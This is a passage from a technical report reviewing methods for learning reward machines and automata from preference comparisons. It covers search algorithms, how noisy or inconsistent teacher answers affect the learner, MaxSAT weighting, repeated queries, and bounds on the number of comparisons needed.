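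More comparisons do not help if the learner never considers the right diagram. Even after a million comparisons, the one-state machine would still predict an even split between co and oc, because it ignores the order of events. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) examines a related problem, in which the learner has mistaken beliefs about hidden states and so miscalculates the trajectory features. As a result, the usual error bounds for logistic models no longer apply directly.

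### Searching for the transitions

With n states and m labels there are nⁿᵐ possible transition tables, including those that differ only in how the states are numbered. Three states and two labels give 729 tables, which a computer can check one by one. The office grid has nine labels, which with four states give about 5 × 10²¹ tables, too many to check this way. A learner must therefore either search selectively or get the transition table from another source.

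In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) search over transitions and rewards together, but they use demonstrations rather than comparisons. They assume that the expert usually chooses the actions with the highest long-term value. To judge a proposed machine, they calculate those values under its rewards, then the probability that the expert would have acted as observed.

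The search uses *simulated annealing*, which makes random changes to the machine, always accepts improvements, and accepts worse ones less often as a "temperature" falls. Topper and colleagues first changed one transition or reward at a time, but the search got stuck because escaping a poor solution often required several changes at once. In the final version, each entry starts with a 50% chance of changing, which falls to between 6% and 8%.

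Topper and colleagues use a prior that favours transitions that earn nothing and stay in the same state. Each transition has a 3/4 probability of zero reward and a 3/5 probability of being a loop. They apply the annealing temperature only to the likelihood, so the prior keeps its full influence, whereas ordinary annealing would weaken both.

They tested the method on three grid worlds and then trained an agent on the best machine from three searches:

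| Task | States | Demonstrated episodes | Machines sampled per search | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge, drying off first if wet | 3 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Deliver coffee | 3 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Deliver weak or strong coffee | 4 | 300 | 10,000 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The agent could outperform the expert because the expert's actions were noisy and the agent fully optimised the inferred rewards. These figures show that the inferred machines led to good behaviour, but a machine can lead to good behaviour without matching the true one.

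The search was also given the true number of states and the possible rewards. The final choice between machines still used the lowest temperature, which was 300 in the coffee task. By this report's calculation, the likelihood of up to 10,000 demonstrated actions therefore counted only as much as that of about 33, so the prior mattered far more than it would in an ordinary Bayesian calculation. Topper and colleagues suggest that *reversible-jump* sampling, which can add and remove parameters as it runs, might let the method learn the number of states.

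The same search could use comparisons if a Bradley–Terry likelihood replaced the model of the expert. Each step might even take less computation, because the learner would only have to run the words through the proposed machine and add up the rewards, rather than solve a planning problem as it must with demonstrations. The learner could also sample only the transitions and calculate the best rewards for each set of transitions, which would make the search space much smaller.

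### Alternating updates and trees

*A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Zhou and Li, 2022) avoids the search by having an engineer draw the diagram. The engineer leaves the rewards as "holes" and can add constraints, for example that the reward for opening a door and the penalty for closing it must not add up to more than zero. Conditions on transitions can refer to the whole trajectory, such as how often the agent has opened a door.

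Zhou and Li's algorithm fills the holes from demonstrations by updating three neural networks in turn. The first is the agent's policy, which trains on the currently most likely rewards. The second is a flexible reward function that learns to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the agent's. The third proposes values for the holes and learns to make the machine's rewards resemble the second network's. The proposals are random because the machine is not differentiable in its holes, which may occur in transition conditions as well as in rewards.

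On three tasks with keys, doors and hidden objects, ten demonstrations were enough for agents to learn faster than with the default reward, which comes only at the end. With one demonstration, average returns were still at least 0.8 on two tasks and 0.7 on the third. Machines fitted in small environments, such as two rooms, also sped up learning in larger ones, such as a nine-room maze.

Much of the method's success depends on constraints supplied by the engineer. Without any constraints on the holes, it failed on the two harder tasks. Constraining only the signs of the rewards restored performance similar to that with the full set of constraints, and on one task learning was faster. A learner using comparisons and an ordinary reward machine would not need the proposal network, since finding the rewards is the concave problem described above.

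A learner could also alternate between the two parts of a reward machine, fitting the rewards to the current diagram and then changing the transitions to suit the rewards. But rewards fitted to a wrong diagram can make any one correction to it look worse than no change, a problem Topper and colleagues encountered.

In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) learn both structure and rewards from comparisons, but the structure is a decision tree without memory. The tree tests the current state and action, for example whether speed exceeds a threshold, and each leaf has a reward. A trajectory's score is the sum of the leaf rewards, each multiplied by the number of steps spent in that leaf. A reward machine's total is the same kind of sum, with transitions in place of leaves.

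Bewley and Lecue's preference model uses a normal distribution instead of a logistic function. The algorithm first estimates a score for each trajectory, then grows a tree by repeatedly choosing the split that best explains those scores, and finally prunes the tree to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty for each leaf. They report efficient learning with both simulated and human answers on four benchmark problems, along with some failures.

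This kind of growth works well because splitting a leaf only redistributes the steps already in it. Splitting an automaton state can change the path a trajectory takes from then on, and so change its counts in every other state, which makes the split much harder for a greedy learner to evaluate.

Another option is to make the automaton differentiable so that gradient methods can adjust its transitions. For each state and label, the learner replaces the single next state with a probability for every next state. It keeps a probability distribution over the current state, calculates the expected reward at each step, and puts each trajectory's expected total reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The resulting function is smooth but no longer concave, because it multiplies transition probabilities by one another and by rewards.

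The learner must eventually round the probabilities to 0 or 1, which can change the machine's behaviour considerably. If each transition goes to the intended state with probability 0.9, the machine has only a 12% chance of following the intended path for 20 steps. Rounding also removes any extra memory the machine kept in the probabilities during training, such as an approximate count of visits.

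Searches covering 2025 and 2026 found no system that uses a likelihood to fit both the transitions and the rewards of an automaton to comparisons. QUINTIC learns both, but with hard constraints. The closest recent papers on reward machines, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* and the later work by Shehab and colleagues, infer the machine from an agent's policy.

### Preferences from a known automaton

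In *RLAF* (reinforcement learning from automaton feedback), Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) derive preferences from an automaton instead of inferring an automaton from preferences. The designer supplies a DFA for the task, a program uses it to rank trajectories, and the learner fits a reward function to the rankings. The aim is to avoid choosing a reward value for each transition by hand.

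The simpler of the two scores multiplies the number of subgoals completed in the right order by a large weight, then subtracts a small multiple of the distance to the next subgoal. The other adds up a value for each DFA transition. The program obtains these values from an agent already trained on a simpler version of the task. The preferences depend only on the order of the scores.

The learned reward depends on the environment state, the DFA state and the action. Instead of the Bradley–Terry model, Alinejad and colleagues use a *margin ranking loss*,

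max(0, m − (R(better) − R(worse))),

which is zero once the better trajectory leads by at least m. In the static version, the learner fits the reward once, to trajectories from a random policy. In the dynamic version, it alternates between improving the policy and fitting the reward to comparisons of new trajectories.

The tests covered four grid worlds of 5 × 5 to 8 × 8 squares, a hilly track with limited energy, and a warehouse robot with a 12-dimensional state. The main measure was reward relative to total steps taken. The dynamic version did best on two of the grids, and both versions were competitive on the other two. On the track and in the warehouse, both versions beat all the alternatives, including a hand-written reward and a reward machine. Transferring transition values from a simpler environment also helped on enlarged grids of up to 20 × 20 squares.

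Alinejad and colleagues checked the transition-value score on 200 trajectories from a dungeon task, where it correlated strongly with the reward received (r = 0.87). In a second test, they let an agent continue from the end of each of 200 partial trajectories. The agent completed the task 94% of the time from those with above-median scores and 73% of the time from the rest.

These results show that a reward learned from rankings can train an agent well, but they don't isolate the benefit of using preferences. The simpler score includes the distance to the next subgoal, while the hand-written reward and the reward machine give rewards only for events and subtract a small penalty at each step. An agent that receives distance information would be expected to learn faster even without preferences. The descriptions of the baselines are also inconsistent. The reward machine gives 1 for each correct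 transition in the main text, but 5 in the appendix, plus 10 at the end. The formula for another baseline, based on temporal logic, assigns a higher potential to states further from completing the task, but the accompanying text says the opposite.

The paper's proof that the learned policy is nearly optimal relies on the strong assumption that training brings the learned return close to the true return on most trajectories. Rankings alone cannot ensure this, because if a reward function satisfies the margin for every pair, so does the same function multiplied by ten.

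Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge that building a DFA for a large environment can be difficult and suggest learning it from demonstrations or natural language. Their program could also serve as a simulated teacher for a learner recovering the automaton from the rankings. The distance term would first have to be removed, because two trajectories can produce the same word and still end at different distances from the next subgoal. The teacher would then rank one above the other based on a difference that no automaton reading only the labels could represent.

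## What inconsistent answers do to the learner

A teacher who judges trajectories partly by distance can be consistent and still seem arbitrary to a learner that receives only the trajectories' labels. A Bradley–Terry model can treat such answers as noise, but a learner that uses hard constraints cannot. Corazza and colleagues point out that existing methods for learning reward machines from observed rewards also assume noise-free rewards. How much harm a wrong answer does and whether asking again helps depend on the source of the error. Uncited examples and calculations below are this report's own.

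### Slips, near-ties, cycles and different readings

| Source of the error | Example with the coffee robot | What happens if the learner repeats the question |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The person prefers b to ba but presses the wrong button | The right answer usually wins |
| Near-tie | The robot fails after three steps in one trajectory and after four in the other, and the person picks one arbitrarily | The answers split about evenly |
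| Cycle | The person prefers x to y for speed, y to z for tidiness and z to x for safety | The same cycle comes back |
| Different reading of "better" | The person counts deliveries, but the learner assumes that only the last step matters | The same answer comes back and may contradict nothing |

Near-ties are a particular problem for REMAP, which needs exact ties to find its groups. For example, Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a program could rank drivers' responses to debris on the road by how often each occurs in dashcam footage. This ranking has no cycles because it compares numbers, but two responses will rarely have exactly the same count. REMAP would then find almost as many groups as words, far more than the list of outputs allows.

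The mistake can also be in the word rather than the answer. If a detector misses a broken vase, the person judges what really happened, but the learner attaches that judgement to a word in which nothing broke. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses this problem for learners that see the outcome of each trace. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* samples several plausible versions of each noisy trace and gives them to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from examples. Neither paper uses comparisons, but a comparison-based learner could sample alternative versions of its words in the same way.

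There is little evidence on how often people contradict themselves about trajectories. Shah and colleagues cite three studies to support their claim that people make fewer errors when comparing items than when judging them one at a time. One study is about teaching robots, but the other two compare rating methods in developmental research and medical image assessment. Shah and colleagues quote no error rates from any of the three.

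A designer can estimate the rate of slips by asking some questions twice. If each question has two possible answers and a person errs independently with probability p each time, their answers to a repeated question differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 10%.

Cycles are a weaker signal. If three words have a true strict order and all three pairs are compared, a cycle appears when only the answer about the best and worst words is wrong, which has probability p(1 − p)², or when only that answer is right, which has probability p²(1 − p). The total is p(1 − p), or 9% when p = 0.1. At least one of the three answers is wrong 27% of the time, so about two thirds of the triples with an error produce no cycle.

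### One wrong answer in each algorithm

Errors are even harder to detect in REMAP's sort. It skips any comparison whose answer follows from earlier ones, so the answers it collects cannot contradict one another, however many are wrong. Contradictions arise only later, from the counterexamples.

Suppose that in the first table of the a…ab run, the teacher mistakenly says that b ties with the empty word. The empty word, a and b then form a single group, and the learner proposes a one-state machine that always outputs 0. The teacher returns b with its true output, 1, which fixes the output of the whole group at 1. After that, every hypothesis outputs 1 after the empty word, so an exact teacher rejects them all. Once the teacher returns the empty word or a as a counterexample, with output 0, the group's output would have to be both 0 and 1, so the solver finds no solution.

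A false preference can cause a failure sooner. If the teacher ranks a above the empty word and b above both, the learner has three groups but only two possible outputs, so the solver fails immediately. QUINTIC is no safer, because it can withdraw its own conjectures but not the teacher's answers.

In the state-merging method, a false tie can do lasting damage without causing a contradiction. In the garden example, a false tie between t (only tulips, rank C) and d (only daisies, rank D) joins the two ranks. The sample may contain hundreds of preferences for words of rank C over words of rank D, but the steps Rahmani and Fu published do not include a check for preferences within a group. They turn each one into the statement that the group ranks at least as high as itself, which is always true. Three well-placed false ties would join all four ranks. Every merge would then be allowed, and the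 learner would return a single state. Even a very careful person would probably give three false ties among the 80,000 or more comparisons in a sample of 700 words.

Other errors harm this method less. If the teacher reverses a preference, two ranks can each come out above the other, but the learner merges states by rank and ignores the order, so the states and transitions are still right. If the teacher reports a preference between two words that are truly tied, other ties usually link them anyway.

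For the SAT method, the effect of a wrong answer depends on whether it completes a chain of comparisons that ranks a failing word above a successful one. In the earlier instance with four words, the empty word fails, b succeeds, and the teacher ranks the empty word above ba. Suppose the teacher wrongly ranks ba above b. Then ba must succeed because it ranks above b, but it must also fail because it ranks below the empty word, so no automaton of any size fits the answers. Without the comparison between the empty word and ba, the same mistake would cause no contradiction, and the learner would look for an automaton that accepts ba.

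A mistake can make the automaton larger than necessary if it doesn't complete a chain of preferences from a known success up to a known failure. Without such a chain, some size always fits, because with enough states the solver can send every word in the data to its own state and choose each verdict freely. The learner keeps adding states until the automaton can reproduce the mistake.

### Finding the answers that conflict

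When a formula has no solution, many solvers can report an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the constraints that has no solution by itself. In the four-word example, the core consists of the verdicts on b and the empty word and the comparisons of ba with each of them. Shah and colleagues use the core to decide which answers to drop. They also suggest showing the conflicting answers to the user, who can correct them before learning continues.

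The core does not show which answer is wrong. If the learner drops all four answers, it loses three correct ones along with the mistake. Asking the four questions again takes more effort, but it keeps the correct answers and will probably fix a slip.

If the solver has tried only k states, a core may mean that the answers are inconsistent or that k is too small. The learner can tell which without the solver by starting from each known success and repeatedly moving to trajectories preferred over the current one. If it never reaches a known failure, a larger automaton fits the answers.

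Shah and colleagues distinguish cycles from answers that rank a failure above a success, and note that a single pass over a diagram of the preferences can detect both. Their SAT encoding misses some cycles. If the teacher ranks three failures in a circle, the constraints require only that all three have the same verdict, which they do. This cycle is harmless, but one that includes both a success and a failure forces two different verdicts to match. No contradiction appears if the learner has not yet asked for either verdict.

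In an appendix, they test the repair on the sixth Tomita language, which accepts words whose numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three. The simulated teacher gave wrong answers 0, 5, 10 or 20% of the time. Whenever an error caused a contradiction, the learner dropped the answers in the core. It needed more queries as the error rate rose, because it had to collect useful answers again after dropping them. The results appear only in a bar chart, whose scale runs to 140 queries. Without errors, and with both kinds of question weighted equally, this language took about nine membership and preference queries.

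The description does not specify whether the teacher also made mistakes on equivalence queries. This matters because a mistake that contradicts no other answer can go undetected until a reliable counterexample exposes it.

After dropping an answer, an L*-style learner has to rebuild its table. In *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning*, Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023) store the answers outside the learner so that it can rebuild without repeating the questions. When a new answer conflicts with a stored one, a separate component keeps the newer answer and restarts the learner, which rebuilds its table from the store. Since a late error can still make the last hypothesis wrong, the method returns the hypothesis that occurred most often during the run.

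They tested it on 36 models of real systems with 4 to 66 states, adding noise to each input or output symbol. Both their method and the standard one repeated each test several times and took a vote. Theirs found the correct machine in 95.5% of runs, compared with 79.5% for the standard method, mainly because it needed fewer repetitions. The amount of noise is unclear. The highest level is given as a probability of 0.1 per symbol in the setup, but as 0.1% in the results, which is a hundred times lower.

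REMAP could store its comparisons in the same way, but it would rarely detect a conflict because its sort makes no redundant comparisons. To detect more, it would have to make extra comparisons that check the ordering it already has.

### Paying for violations

A learner can give each answer a weight and use a MaxSAT solver to choose which ones to violate, instead of finding the wrong answers and removing them. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) does this for temporal logic formulas and traces marked as good or bad. The solver must satisfy all the *hard* constraints, which make the result a valid formula. The constraint that the formula classifies a given trace correctly is *soft*, and violating it adds that trace's weight to the total violated weight. The weights of all the traces sum to 1. The learner starts with formulas of size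 1 and increases the size until the total violated weight is at most a chosen threshold κ.

They report that their algorithms were faster than an earlier exact method and found smaller formulas, especially on noisy data. An exact method can always fit the data if no trace is marked both good and bad, but the formula may just list the differences between individual traces. Because the MaxSAT problem becomes slow to solve for large formulas, they also offer a variant that arranges several small formulas in a decision tree.

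The same idea works for comparisons. In the SAT encoding, a comparison produces one constraint for every pair of states, so the learner needs a way to switch them all off together. It can add a true-or-false variable h(c) for each comparison c, meaning that the automaton respects c. If c says that v is better than w, the hard constraints become

h(c) and x(w, j) and x(v, i) ⇒ (z(j) ⇒ z(i)),

and the only soft constraint is h(c) itself. For comparisons of total reward, the hard constraint is h(c) ⇒ V(v) > V(w). QUINTIC already uses a solver that accepts weights, but it also compares last-step rewards by a fixed rule that takes the answers at face value, so that rule would have to change too.

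Weights can reflect how much the designer trusts each answer. Suppose the teacher errs with probability p and is equally likely to give either of the two wrong answers to a preference query. The right answer is then 2(1 − p)/p times as likely as a particular wrong one, and the natural weight is the logarithm of this ratio. This weight is 2.9 for an error rate of 10% and 5.3 for 1%. With these weights, the solver searches for the machine that makes all the answers together most likely.

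With a threshold like κ, the learner cannot distinguish a mistake from a rare rule. The coffee machine that ignores broken decorations is wrong about only 3.5% of random words. If the learner has verdicts on a large random sample and κ is 5%, it will probably stop at that machine and treat every penalty for a broken decoration as an error by the teacher.

### Asking the same question again

Repeating questions requires no change to the learner. Suppose REMAP needs 1,460 comparisons, the number Hsiung and colleagues' fitted curve gives for 1,000 words. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking each question once will produce about 146 wrong answers.

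Now suppose it asks each question fifteen times and takes the majority. The majority can be wrong only if the teacher errs at least eight times out of fifteen, which has probability

C(15, 8) × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁷ + … + C(15, 15) × 0.1¹⁵ ≈ 0.000034,

where C(15, 8) is the number of ways to choose which eight answers are wrong. Across 1,460 questions, the chance of any wrong majority is at most 1,460 times this, or about 4.9%. The learner has to ask 21,900 questions to achieve it. Thirteen repetitions would leave a chance of about 14%.

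The learner can save more than half of these questions by stopping as soon as one answer is five votes ahead of the others combined. This takes 6.25 questions on average, and the chance of stopping at a wrong answer is at most 1/(1 + 9⁵), or about 0.000017. The whole run then takes about 9,100 questions, with a risk of error of about 2.5%.

*Noisy sorting* algorithms are another way to reduce the number of questions. To insert a word into a sorted list, the learner repeatedly halves the section where the word might belong. Before each halving, it rechecks that the word lies between the two ends of the section, and it backs up if the answers indicate that it doesn't. A wrong answer then usually leads to a few extra questions instead of a permanently misplaced word. This method saves the most questions when the list has many distinct ranks. It saves few for a reward machine with two or three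 outputs, because most comparisons are ties and the learner needs several answers about each word to place it reliably.

These figures assume that the teacher reports a true tie as a tie nine times out of ten. If the teacher instead always picks a winner, choosing at random between equally good words, the learner must infer ties from split votes. It could, for example, declare a tie whenever fewer than twelve of fifteen answers agree. This rule would turn 3.5% of true ties into preferences and, with a 10% error rate, 5.6% of true preferences into ties. Over 1,460 comparisons, the learner would make about 50 to 80 mistakes, so fifteen repetitions are far too few for a teacher of this kind.

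Repeating a question does not help when the errors are systematic. A person who judges by total reward will say that b ties with ba all fifteen times, and the vote will make a learner that assumes class comparison very confident in the wrong answer. Asking fifteen different people helps only if most of them share the intended reading. Even individually consistent people can produce a cycle when their votes are combined. If one person ranks x above y above z, another y above z above x, and a third z above x above y, then x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each by two votes to one.

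Before learning starts, a designer can check whether the person interprets "better" differently than intended. The designer can ask them to compare b with ba in a practice task whose machine is known, such as the a…ab task.

### Noise or another state

Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023) also study persistent errors in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*. They ran a variant of L* on random DFAs with about 20 to 60 states, with a teacher that gave the wrong verdict on a small random share of words. The teacher always repeated its verdict on a given word, so asking again could not help. The learner could recover only by finding an automaton that fitted most of the words and ignored the exceptions. The table shows averages over fifty automata.

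| Words with a wrong verdict | Words that the learned automaton gets wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.4% |
| 0.25% | 0.33% |
| 0.15% | 0.027% |
| 0.1% | 0.006% |

Below a noise level of about 0.25%, the learned automaton was more accurate than the teacher. Above that level it was less accurate, and at 1% it was wrong about twelve times as often as the teacher. The teacher gave verdicts rather than comparisons, and the words were long, averaging 99 labels, but the threshold is still far below the 10% in the repetition example.

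The learner adds a state for each counterexample, including the false ones. It seldom reached an automaton that passed the sampled check, so Ye and colleagues stopped it after 250 rounds, when the automaton averaged about twice the size of the original. They then tried returning the smallest earlier automaton that was almost equivalent to the last one. When the noise was low enough for learning to help, this cut the size by about a third with little effect on accuracy.

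They also tested errors that follow a pattern, using a faulty device that accepted extra words whenever a running count of certain labels was zero or less. At every noise level, the learned automaton was closer to the faulty device than to the original, and further from the original than the faulty device was, because the learner was approximating the pattern in the errors. A person who interprets "better" differently also makes errors that follow a pattern.

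Whether the learner should treat an answer that contradicts its machine as noise or add a state to explain it depends on the error rate. Suppose the learner has the wrong two-state machine for the a…ab task. The machine predicts that b and bab tie, but the teacher says that b is better. With two labels and two outputs, there are 64 two-state machines and 5,832 three-state machines, if machines that differ only in how their states are numbered are counted separately. If the two sizes have equal prior probability, and so do all machines of the same size, then the log prior probability of a particular three-state machine is lower than that of a particular two-state machine by ln(5,832/64), or about 4.5.

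At an error rate of 10%, dismissing one answer as a mistake carries a penalty of 2.9, so the learner should keep the smaller machine until a second answer contradicts it. At 1%, the penalty is 5.3, and one contradiction is enough to justify the third state. A learner that assumes no errors, as REMAP does, adds the state at once. Assuming too high an error rate makes a learner slow to add states that the task needs.

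A new question can distinguish a missing state from a slip better than a repeated question can. The two-state machine also predicts that b ties with baab and bbb. If the machine lacks a state, the teacher will probably prefer b in both comparisons, but if the answer about bab was a slip, the teacher will probably report two ties. The test works because a random slip on one word doesn't make slips on related words more likely. It can't distinguish a missing state from a teacher who judges by total reward, because interpreting "better" differently also consistently changes the answers about related words.

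## How many comparisons are needed

Repeating questions to guard against the teacher's mistakes multiplies the number a learner asks, so a designer first needs to know how many it asks when the teacher makes no mistakes. Among automaton learners that choose their own comparisons, only REMAP has a proven upper limit on this number, and in tests it stayed well below that limit.

### REMAP's worst case

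The limit depends on four quantities. The smallest correct Moore machine has n states, there are |Σ| labels and |O| possible outputs, and the longest counterexample has m labels. Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP makes at most

n + |O| − 1

equivalence queries and on the order of

mn² ln(mn²)

comparisons. "On the order of" hides constant factors, and here it also hides |Σ| and |O|, which they treat as fixed.

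The first limit comes from the termination proof, which counts n + |O| − 1 steps from one state and no fixed outputs to n states and |O| fixed outputs. Each step is a rejected query, so the count appears to omit the last query, which the teacher accepts. A finer count, this report's own, shows that the limit holds with that query included. At most n − 1 rejections add a state. Every other rejection corrects the number of one group, which can happen at most |O| − 1 times, because once every possible output has a group, the order of the groups determines all the numbers. Adding the accepted query to these n + |O| − 2 possible rejections gives n + |O| − 1.

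L* and related algorithms need at most n equivalence queries, according to the survey *Model Learning* (2019). REMAP may need up to |O| − 1 more because it has to guess the numerical values.

The limit on comparisons comes from the size of the table:

1. The state prefixes start with the empty word. Closing the table adds at most n − 1 more, and each counterexample adds at most m, so there are at most n + m(n + |O| − 1).
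2. Each prefix also appears with every label appended, which multiplies the number of rows by 1 + |Σ|.
3. The suffixes start with the empty word, and each repair of an inconsistency adds one. There are at most n − 1 repairs, so at most n suffixes.

The number of distinct words N is therefore at most

(n + m(n + |O| − 1)) × (1 + |Σ|) × n.

With |Σ| and |O| fixed, the number of words N grows as mn². Sorting N words by randomized quicksort takes on the order of N ln N comparisons, so the total is on the order of mn² ln(mn²).

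For the a…ab machine, with three states, two labels, two outputs and a counterexample of three labels, the formulas allow four equivalence queries and 135 words. The run used two queries and 14 words.

The hidden factor |Σ|, the number of labels, can matter more than the visible factors. For a machine with five states and two outputs, and counterexamples at most ten labels long, the table can hold up to 83,525 words if the learner uses all 256 labels of the office grid. Using only the nine labels that can occur lowers that limit to 3,250.

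The factor m is avoidable. Wissmann (2026), in *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*, used the proof assistant Agda to check a limit for L#, a newer relative of L* that learns Mealy machines:

(|Σ| + 1)n(n + 1) + (n + 1)⌈log₂ m⌉ + 1 queries.

For five states, nine labels and m = 10, that is 325. This number grows only logarithmically with the length of the counterexample, because the learner finds the faulty step by binary search instead of adding every prefix to the table.

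REMAP could do the same with comparisons, although this variant is the report's own. The learner replaces the first i labels of the counterexample with the table's prefix for the state that the hypothesis reaches after them, then asks whether the new word ties with the counterexample. The two words tie at i = 0 because they are identical. If the diagram is wrong, they no longer tie when all the labels are replaced. The learner can find a place where the answer changes with about log₂ m comparisons, and the labels after it form a suffix that separates two words the table had wrongly put in one state.

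In the counterexample bab, replacing b changes nothing because b is already a prefix in the table. Replacing ba with the empty word gives b, which is preferred to bab, so the suffix b separates ba from the empty word. The table then needs eleven words instead of fourteen.

### The measured curve

Hsiung and colleagues also counted the comparisons that REMAP made with exact equivalence queries, running it 100 times on each target machine. The averages closely follow the curve

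0.2114 N ln N,

where N is the number of distinct words in the final table (R² = 0.993). L* would need exactly N membership queries for the same table. For N = 1,000, the curve gives about 1,460 comparisons against 1,000 membership queries.

The early version of REMAP, which compared every pair, would have needed 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 words. Quicksort would still need about 11,000 if no two words tied. Most of the remaining saving probably comes from ties, since quicksort can set aside all the words that tie with the one it is comparing against.

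The curve is unreliable for tables of fewer than about 110 words, where it falls below the minimum number of comparisons a sort needs. Sorting N words takes at least N − 1 comparisons, because each comparison links only two words and the sort has to link them all. For the fourteen words of the a…ab run, the curve gives eight comparisons, but any sort needs at least thirteen.

REMAP made significantly more comparisons when the teacher checked hypotheses on sampled words instead of exactly, but the number still grew as N ln N.

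### Placing a word by binary search

REMAP can classify words without fully sorting them. Under class comparison, the words fall into k classes, and the learner can keep one representative of each, in order. It compares a new word with the middle representative. If they tie, the word belongs to that class. Otherwise, the learner rules out that class and all the classes on one side of it.

If the learner already has a representative of every class, it can classify a word with one comparison when there are two or three classes and with two when there are four to seven. For k classes, it needs at most log₂ k comparisons, rounded down. If the word might belong to a class the learner hasn't met yet, it may need one more comparison. Classifying N words therefore takes on the order of N log k comparisons, which grows in proportion to N when the number of outputs is fixed.

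For example, the vehicle manoeuvres that Hsiung and colleagues mention could be graded safe, risky, dangerous or fatal. The learner first compares a new manoeuvre with a known risky one. If the new one is better, it is safe, and if they tie, it is risky. If it is worse, the learner compares it with a known dangerous one to determine whether it is dangerous or fatal.

This search is the same as a game of guessing a number from the answers "too high", "too low" and "correct". Wissmann proves that no strategy can guarantee finishing within log₂ M guesses when the number lies in an agreed range of M numbers. The base is 2 rather than 3 because "correct" ends the game, so only the other two answers leave numbers to search.

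When there are two classes and the learner knows an example of each, a comparison gives the same information as a membership query. If the learner compares a new word with the known failure, a tie means that the word fails and a win means that it succeeds. The first strict preference supplies both examples. In the a…ab run, the learner could compare every word with the empty word. It would find that a ties and b wins, and each later comparison would reveal the output of one more word. Thirteen comparisons would fill the table for which L* needed fourteen membership queries.

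When REMAP has only two or three outputs to distinguish, the 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 words could fall to about 1,000. This reduction depends on having a representative of every class. If the designer's list contains an output that the machine never uses, the learner can't confirm that it has found every class. It can still limit the number of comparisons by comparing each new word with the most common class first, since most words will tie.

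### Why total reward has no such shortcut

Binary search works under class comparison because there are few classes and a tie reveals the output of the word's last state. Neither holds for comparisons of total reward. With outputs 0 and 1, a word of ten labels can have any total from 0 to 10, and the range grows with the length of the word. The table has to record each word's last output, and a tie between two totals doesn't show that the last outputs match.

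QUINTIC's rule for comparing two last outputs can take four comparisons and still leave the pair undecided. A representative of the output 2 doesn't help the learner recognize another 2, because each answer gives only the sign of the lead, not its size.

To test whether the last output of a word w is 2, the learner needs a reference word whose total is known to be exactly 2 more than that of w without its last label. The last output is 2 if and only if w ties with the reference. But the machine may not produce such a total for any word. Wissmann illustrates the same problem with a balance and 100-gram weights. A 750-gram item is heavier than seven weights and lighter than eight, so the scales never balance.

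The exception is a set of outputs with at most one positive and one negative value, for which each word takes only one comparison.

QUINTIC also has to store every prefix of each suffix. By this report's count, this can raise the number of suffixes from n to 1 + n(n − 1)/2, or from five to eleven for a five-state machine. Hsiung and colleagues give no upper bound on the number of queries QUINTIC makes.

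### A lower limit from counting machines

No learner can identify a machine with fewer answers than it takes to distinguish that machine from all the others. A comparison has three possible answers, so q comparisons can produce at most 3^q different sequences of answers. If M machines are possible, the learner may need at least

q = log₃ M

comparisons, because with fewer, two machines would give the same answers throughout.

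*Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* (2014) quotes a lower limit on M. For n ≥ 3, at least

2ⁿ × n^((|Σ| − 1)n)

languages have a smallest DFA with exactly n states. A learner that knows only the maximum size faces more candidates, since it must add up the counts for all the sizes below.

For three states and two labels, the formula gives 216 languages. Four comparisons have only 81 possible sequences of answers and five have 243, so some target requires at least five. For five states and nine labels, the count is 2⁵ × 5⁴⁰, and

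log₃(2⁵ × 5⁴⁰) = 5 × 0.631 + 40 × 1.465 ≈ 61.8,

so at least 62 comparisons are necessary. Membership queries have two answers instead of three, and the same calculation gives 98.

Counting alone thus does not rule out that comparisons are more efficient than membership queries. In practice, a learner is unlikely to finish in 62 comparisons, because each one would have to split the remaining machines into three equal parts. Under class comparison with two outputs, the teacher can also prevent this by calling every pair of words equal for as long as possible.

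The calculation also assumes that all the information comes from comparisons. Counterexamples can supply much of it, so a learner that receives them may need fewer comparisons.

The lower limit grows roughly as |Σ|n log n. With binary search for both counterexamples and classes, REMAP's table would need on the order of |Σ|n² log k comparisons. For a fixed number of classes, this exceeds the lower limit by a factor of about n / log n. A better algorithm might narrow this gap, but the number of comparisons would still depend on the number of labels.

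### Combination locks

Without counterexamples, a learner may need far more queries in the worst case. According to *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023), Edward Moore showed that membership queries alone cannot identify a DFA in finite time. Angluin later showed that they can if the learner knows the number of states, but the algorithm may need exponentially many queries.

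Suppose the target is a combination lock that accepts a single word of 20 labels, each a or b, and rejects everything else. Its smallest DFA has 22 states, one for each number of correct labels so far (0 to 20) and a sink. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, such locks. When the learner asks about a word, a "reject" answer rules out at most one of them. In the worst case, the learner has to ask 1,048,575 questions, even if it knows from the start that the target is a 20-label lock. If it doesn't know the size, it can never stop, because a longer lock would have given the same answers.

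The same argument applies to comparisons. Under class comparison, all words tie with one another except the combination, so a tie rules out only the two words compared. The learner may need 2¹⁹ (524,288) comparisons, which is half as many questions but still exponential.

Comparing total rewards doesn't help either. If the machine gives a reward of 1 when the combination is completed and 0 at every other step, a longer word contains only one candidate combination, its first 20 labels, so each tie again rules out at most two combinations.

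One equivalence query solves the problem if the teacher returns a counterexample. The learner proposes the machine that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the combination. Without a counterexample, a "no" to a proposed lock rules out only that lock. More generally, Wissmann proves in Agda that no algorithm can learn every DFA with a polynomial number of queries if the teacher answers equivalence queries with only "yes" or "no".

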